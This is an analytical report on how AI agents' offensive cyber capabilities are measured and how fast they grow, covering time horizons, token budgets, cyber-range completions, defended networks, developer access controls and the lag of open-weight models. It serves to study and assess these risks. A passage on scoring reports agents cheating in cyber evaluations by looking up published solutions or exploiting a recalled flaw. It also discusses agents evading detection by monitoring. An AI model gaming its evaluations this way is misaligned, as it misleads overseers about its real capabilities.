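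The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by Lyptus Research involving ten professional security experts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

| Estimate | Models | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | about five years to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
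| Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

The recent doubling times are close to each other, despite the different tasks and success rates. They are also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results for models since late 2024. The longer trends differ more. Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 is almost twice as long as Peters's.

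The horizons themselves are not directly comparable between the two studies. Going from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would take almost five doublings in about eight months, or one every seven weeks. Neither study found growth nearly that fast, so differences in how they measured horizons must explain much of the gap. Peters (2025) acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons* that the first study gave models only one attempt at each task.

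The Lyptus horizon also depends heavily on the token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the research, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed attempts with ten million tokens.

Part of the increase in the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours may come from having a second try rather than from the larger budget. If attempts were independent and success followed a logistic curve with a slope of 1, rerunning the failures with the same budget would lengthen the horizon to about 7.5 hours. The actual effect should be smaller, because agents tend to get the same result when they repeat a task.

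### Progress with larger budgets

AISI and Irregular had already found that older test limits were too small for cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed agents up to 1,000 turns and saw the same general pattern. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

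AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that it ran enough attempts to show that larger token budgets helped, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models were tested on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and one that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

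The number of steps that agents completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Agents completed up to 59% more steps with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and there was no sign of a plateau. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 of the 32 steps in the corporate task with 10 million tokens and about 16 with up to 100 million.

The 59% is a relative increase. For Opus 4.6, the six extra steps are only about 19% of the range. If each further tenfold increase in tokens had also added six steps, it would have needed tens of billions of tokens to complete the range reliably.

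With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, newer models completed more steps on the corporate range. The average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget raised its average by almost as much, or slightly less than about eight steps.

No agent in the study completed either range. The best attempt at The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best attempt completed three.

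### From partial progress to full completion

Agents began to complete The Last Ones within weeks. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps per attempt. It failed to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office systems, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

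AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's May post. The Decoder's earlier article on AISI's tests, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, reports 2 of 10, but a difference of one success is too small to matter.

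By July, more models could complete the range. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model for cyber tasks, averaged 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The best completion rates were 6 and 7 out of 10.

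On this range, Kimi K3's average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and came out about five months earlier. Both models had a limit of 100 million tokens.

### Average steps and full completions

The average number of steps completed is useful for comparing agents that never finish, because it counts partial progress. The number of full completions shows how often an agent reaches the goal.

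| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Two agents that average 16 steps can have different chances of finishing. The first might finish half the time and fail at the first step the rest of the time, while the second might always stop at step 16 and never reach the goal.

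A few complete runs can also raise the average considerably. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across ten attempts. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only a little more than Opus 4.6.

The steps also differ in length. The March study estimated that an expert would need about six of the 14 hours for the first 22 steps, an average of about 16 minutes per step, compared with about 48 minutes per step for the last ten. An agent that reached step 22 had therefore completed 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, measured in human time.

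If the later steps are also harder for agents, an agent's average number of completed steps will make it look better than its completion rate does. An agent that had the same chance of failing at every step and could not recover would average about 12 steps if it finished 10% of its attempts, and about 18 if it finished 30%. Kimi K3, which finished 10%, averaged 17 steps, and Mythos Preview, which finished 30%, averaged 22. Failures concentrated in the later steps would produce these gaps, but ten attempts per model are too few to be confident that this is the cause.

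### What ten attempts can establish

One successful attempt is enough to show that an agent can complete a range. Estimating how often it would succeed takes many more. If attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, these are the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate:

| Observed result | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
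| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Ten failures don't show that an agent can't complete a range. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten in a row 35% of the time. The difference between Opus 4.6, which had no completions, and Kimi K3, which had one, could easily be luck.

Even the improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is uncertain based on The Last Ones alone. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split their nine successes in 20 total attempts at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it was better.

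The difference on Zero Energy is much clearer. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts and were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would have all three failures and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12 successes would be 1 in 455.

More attempts on the same range would give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but only for that network. An agent might succeed nine times out of ten on The Last Ones and fail every time on another network that would take a person just as long. AISI had only two ranges in May, so it calculated its time horizons from the larger suite of short exercises.

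## What do long-task results mean for judging cyber capability?

Completing a long cyber task shows that an agent can do it under the test conditions, but failing shows much less, because the agent might have succeeded with a larger budget, a better scaffold or another try. Published scores are therefore better evidence that a capability exists than that it doesn't. How dangerous the capability is also depends on whether an attacker can tolerate failed attempts and on how well the target is defended.

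### Scores as lower bounds

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still getting further through The Last Ones, a cyber range, when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve with more tokens. Its success rate at that limit is therefore a lower bound on what it could achieve with a larger budget. The same applies to agents that never finished the range, such as Opus 4.6.

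Factors other than the budget can also lower a score. GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the long scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, but Irregular cautioned that finding the model's upper limit might require other scaffolds and prompting methods.

An agent's success also depends on how much information it has. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks in *AgentCyberRange*. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 31.7% of the network tasks, and 46.3% when given more specific hints. An attacker who already knew something about the target could presumably help an agent in the same way.

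A failure is better evidence of a real limit if the agent stopped making progress long before its budget ran out, and if the testers tried several scaffolds and made many attempts. Few published cyber tests meet all these conditions.

A perfect score is a lower bound on a model's capability too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI has stopped using two older cyber tests because its models had become too good at them.

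Scores can also be too high, in which case they aren't lower bounds. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score is partly due to memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, so memory does not explain the whole improvement.

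Cheating has a similar effect, so a success shows what an agent can do only if someone has checked how it succeeded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, describe a team of agents that retrieved 19 of the 27 hidden texts on a practice network. The agents had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the 19 as legitimate.

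### Which success rate matters?

A 50% horizon is useful for following trends because it is the easiest to measure precisely, and the choice of threshold often barely affects the doubling time. In November 2025, for example, AISI estimated the same doubling time for 50% and 80% cyber horizons.

The horizon depends heavily on the success threshold. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon and a logistic curve with a slope of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and 10% of the time on nine-hour tasks. An attacker who gets only one chance would care about the 80% horizon, while one who can fail nine times without consequences might care more about the 10% horizon, which is 36 times longer.

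The 10% horizon is also much less certain. For the same agent, it would be 5.6 hours on the earlier Weibull curve (κ = 0.7) but 3.3 hours with a constant failure rate. To measure rare successes, testers therefore have to run many attempts at long tasks instead of extrapolating from a curve fitted mostly to shorter ones.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it fails three times in a row with a probability of 0.7³, or about 34%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore about 66%. Even agents with low success rates can become likely to succeed if they can make enough attempts:

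| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |

These figures are probably too high for repeated attacks on one real network, because the attempts would not be independent. An agent that misunderstands a network once is likely to misunderstand it again, and METR's agents repeated their results on the same task more often than they would have if each attempt were independent. In the extreme case, an agent might always succeed against three networks out of ten and never against the other seven. Its average success rate would be 30%, but attacking each network three times instead of once would not let it succeed against any more of them.

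The results on The Last Ones are less extreme, since the same agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same network. Retrying would probably help there, although the success rate on one cyber range may not carry over to a real company's network.

A failed attempt may also alert the network's defenders. Suppose they have a 50% chance of noticing each failure and shutting the attacker out. The chance of success within three attempts then falls from 66% to 44%. If they always notice, it falls to 30%, because the attacker gets no second attempt.

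Other differences favour the attacker. On a second attempt, an agent can use what it discovered on the first. An attacker who doesn't care which company is hit can try many, and an agent that can't get into one network may still get into another. A company doesn't necessarily find out about failed attacks on others.

Some testers now publish results that allow for retries. Irregular, for example, reports both a model's average success rate on its long scenarios and the number of scenarios the model solved at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of the 10 scenarios at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 9, although their average success rates were much lower. The average is a better guide to how an attacker with one chance would do, while the count is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve if nobody intervened.

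### Skills in isolation and in sequence

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests of single skills miss much of what determines whether an operation succeeds. A model that analyses networks well and writes good code may still fail when it has to do these things in the right order, choose between routes with incomplete information, or fix problems it has caused. These failures have little chance to occur in a short test.

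Irregular distinguishes tests of one skill, tests of a sequence of steps, and tests of a whole operation with several possible routes. It bases its scenarios on real incidents but builds new networks for them and keeps them private, so that models can't have seen the solutions. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the agent and simulated employees whose level of suspicion depends on their jobs.

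The results for three OpenAI models show how different the two kinds of score can be:

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Avoiding detection | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Irregular tested the last two models side by side but tested GPT-5.2-Codex earlier, so small differences from that row mean little. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives slightly different figures for Sol, based on an earlier set of 11 scenarios. Sol solved 7 of them at least once, and its average success rate was 28%.

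Irregular concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex knew the individual techniques but could not reliably combine them. Compounding errors may explain part of this gap, even if the model has no special weakness in planning. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would complete 10 steps 11% of the time and 20 steps 1% of the time.

Compounding explains Astra's results less well. A model that never fails at the individual skills should complete every sequence of them, but Astra failed 41% of its attempts at the long scenarios. The single-skill tasks may be easier than the steps in a scenario, or sequencing may be a separate difficulty, as Irregular argues. The scenarios may also require the agent to avoid detection, which Astra managed only about half the time.

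Irregular also writes that tests of single skills underestimate the risk. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they would have overestimated it, since someone who saw only its scores of about 80% might have expected it to complete at least some of the long scenarios, and it completed none. The tests do understate the later progress. Sol already scored 94% on network attacks, so Astra could improve on that by at most six percentage points, but Astra's score on long scenarios was more than double Sol's.

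CyScenarioBench has only about ten scenarios, and because they are private, outsiders can't check how realistic they are. Irregular acknowledges that simulated networks can't fully reproduce real defences or human behaviour, and that its measurements of how errors accumulate are still coarse.

### What happens when someone defends the network?

Most published results on cyber ranges come from undefended networks. AISI notes that its early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts.

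After Mythos Preview's first completions of The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended networks. It planned new ranges with monitoring and a real-time response to intruders, but the Zero Energy range still had no team of defenders.

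Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of defenders directly by running the same attacks with and without them. Opus 4.6 was the attacker, and other AI agents defended the network. The attacker had an hour to retrieve hidden texts from a network of 6 computers or one of 30:

| Defence | 6 computers | 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 texts | 20 of 30 texts |
| An agent on one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
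| An agent on every computer | none | none |
| One agent in control of all computers | none | none |

Protecting every computer stopped the attack completely, but protecting only one hardly helped because the attacker could usually go around it. The cheapest complete defence of the large network cost $1.31 in model use.

That success is less impressive than it looks, because on the large network the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. A company that did this would lock out its own staff and customers too. A fairer test would also score defenders on whether the network kept working.

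The researchers also used two professional training ranges, where the defender had passwords for every computer and a 30-minute head start. On one range, the attacker took over all 16 computers when unopposed, but none when it faced the defender. On the other, the defender cut the number of captured computers by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. When a smaller model defended that range, it locked itself out of the network, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defence.

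AgentCyberRange also has some networks with defences, including honeypots, which are decoy systems that expose intruders who touch them. Liu and colleagues found that agents triggered the decoys, left warning signs, and got different results when they repeated a task, but sometimes found ways around the defences. The study did not compare the same networks with and without defences, so its low success rates don't show how much the defences helped.

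Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and attackers have since become much better at the other parts of the job. They may not have improved much at avoiding detection, since Irregular's scores for it have stayed close to 50% from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra. If that also holds in real networks, good monitoring could remain effective for longer than the results on undefended ranges suggest.

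### How developers use the results

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, shows how a developer turns such evidence into a decision. OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
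- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach this level. Besides automated tests, OpenAI relied on long experiments in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded against a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that that version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also succeeded against a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

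Irregular's results for the same model were more mixed. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's decision makes sense if failures are weak evidence. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't cancel its successes in OpenAI's, because the targets, tools and time allowed were different. But the first condition gives no number for "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to use its judgement.

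OpenAI released the model even though it had reached the Critical level. The company tightened security around the model's files, monitored its internal use, and required new safety tests before more staff could use it. It also strengthened the safeguards in the public version and updated a programme that gives approved security workers greater access. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the published cyber scores come from a version with special access, so they don't measure what an ordinary user can get the model to do.

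A developer can also impose restrictions before a test has demonstrated the capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes OpenAI's lower "High" level as a conservative measure that early-warning results can trigger. This is reasonable because test results are lower bounds on capability, and a developer that waited for proof would act only after the model had the capability.

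Other developers also give different users different levels of access. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners.

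### How long until anyone can download it?

Restricting access works only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run the model. Users can often remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

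Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this delay at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cyber index. If the same delay applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities in about March or April 2027.

In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag depended on the kind of task. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. On the long cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

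Open-weight models may therefore lag further behind on long operations than on single skills. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether the models stopped at a particular step because they lacked the cyber skill or because they were bad at sustaining a long task.

The July and October estimates don't show that the delay has grown, because they come from different tests and models. AISI also warned that its result might not hold after the large improvements in closed models in April.

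A delay of several months matters more when progress is fast. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best model's horizon is about 2.6 times as long as that of a model six and a half months behind.

Lower prices could make up for part of the difference by allowing more attempts. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But extra attempts help only if the cheaper model has some chance of succeeding, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

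### Using agents for defence

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff spent two weeks testing a separate copy of their own research platform. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

The agents found several serious problems that AISI had not known about and then fixed. The most important one would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

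The staff tried three methods. Asking a coding agent to review the source code was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems. Many were false alarms or less serious than reported, and only the most experienced engineers could sort them, so this method took the most human time. The other two methods were letting an agent explore the running system and having a security researcher guide the agent and approve each action. Both took more preparation but gave more conclusive results, and both found the five-step problem.

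Defenders have an advantage over attackers when an agent is unreliable. They can run it against their own system repeatedly with no risk of being shut out, so an agent that finds a serious flaw in only three of ten attempts is still very useful. The work of checking false alarms limits how many times they can practically run it.

The exercise is one case study, and AISI did not compare the agents with a team of human testers given the same two weeks. But it provides evidence about a real system, which benchmarks can't. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes similar defensive work, also cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

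AISI's test system had the same monitoring as the real one, so the exercise also showed what the defenders would have noticed. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced system flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour. Whether a failed attack is detected therefore depends partly on which monitoring the target uses.
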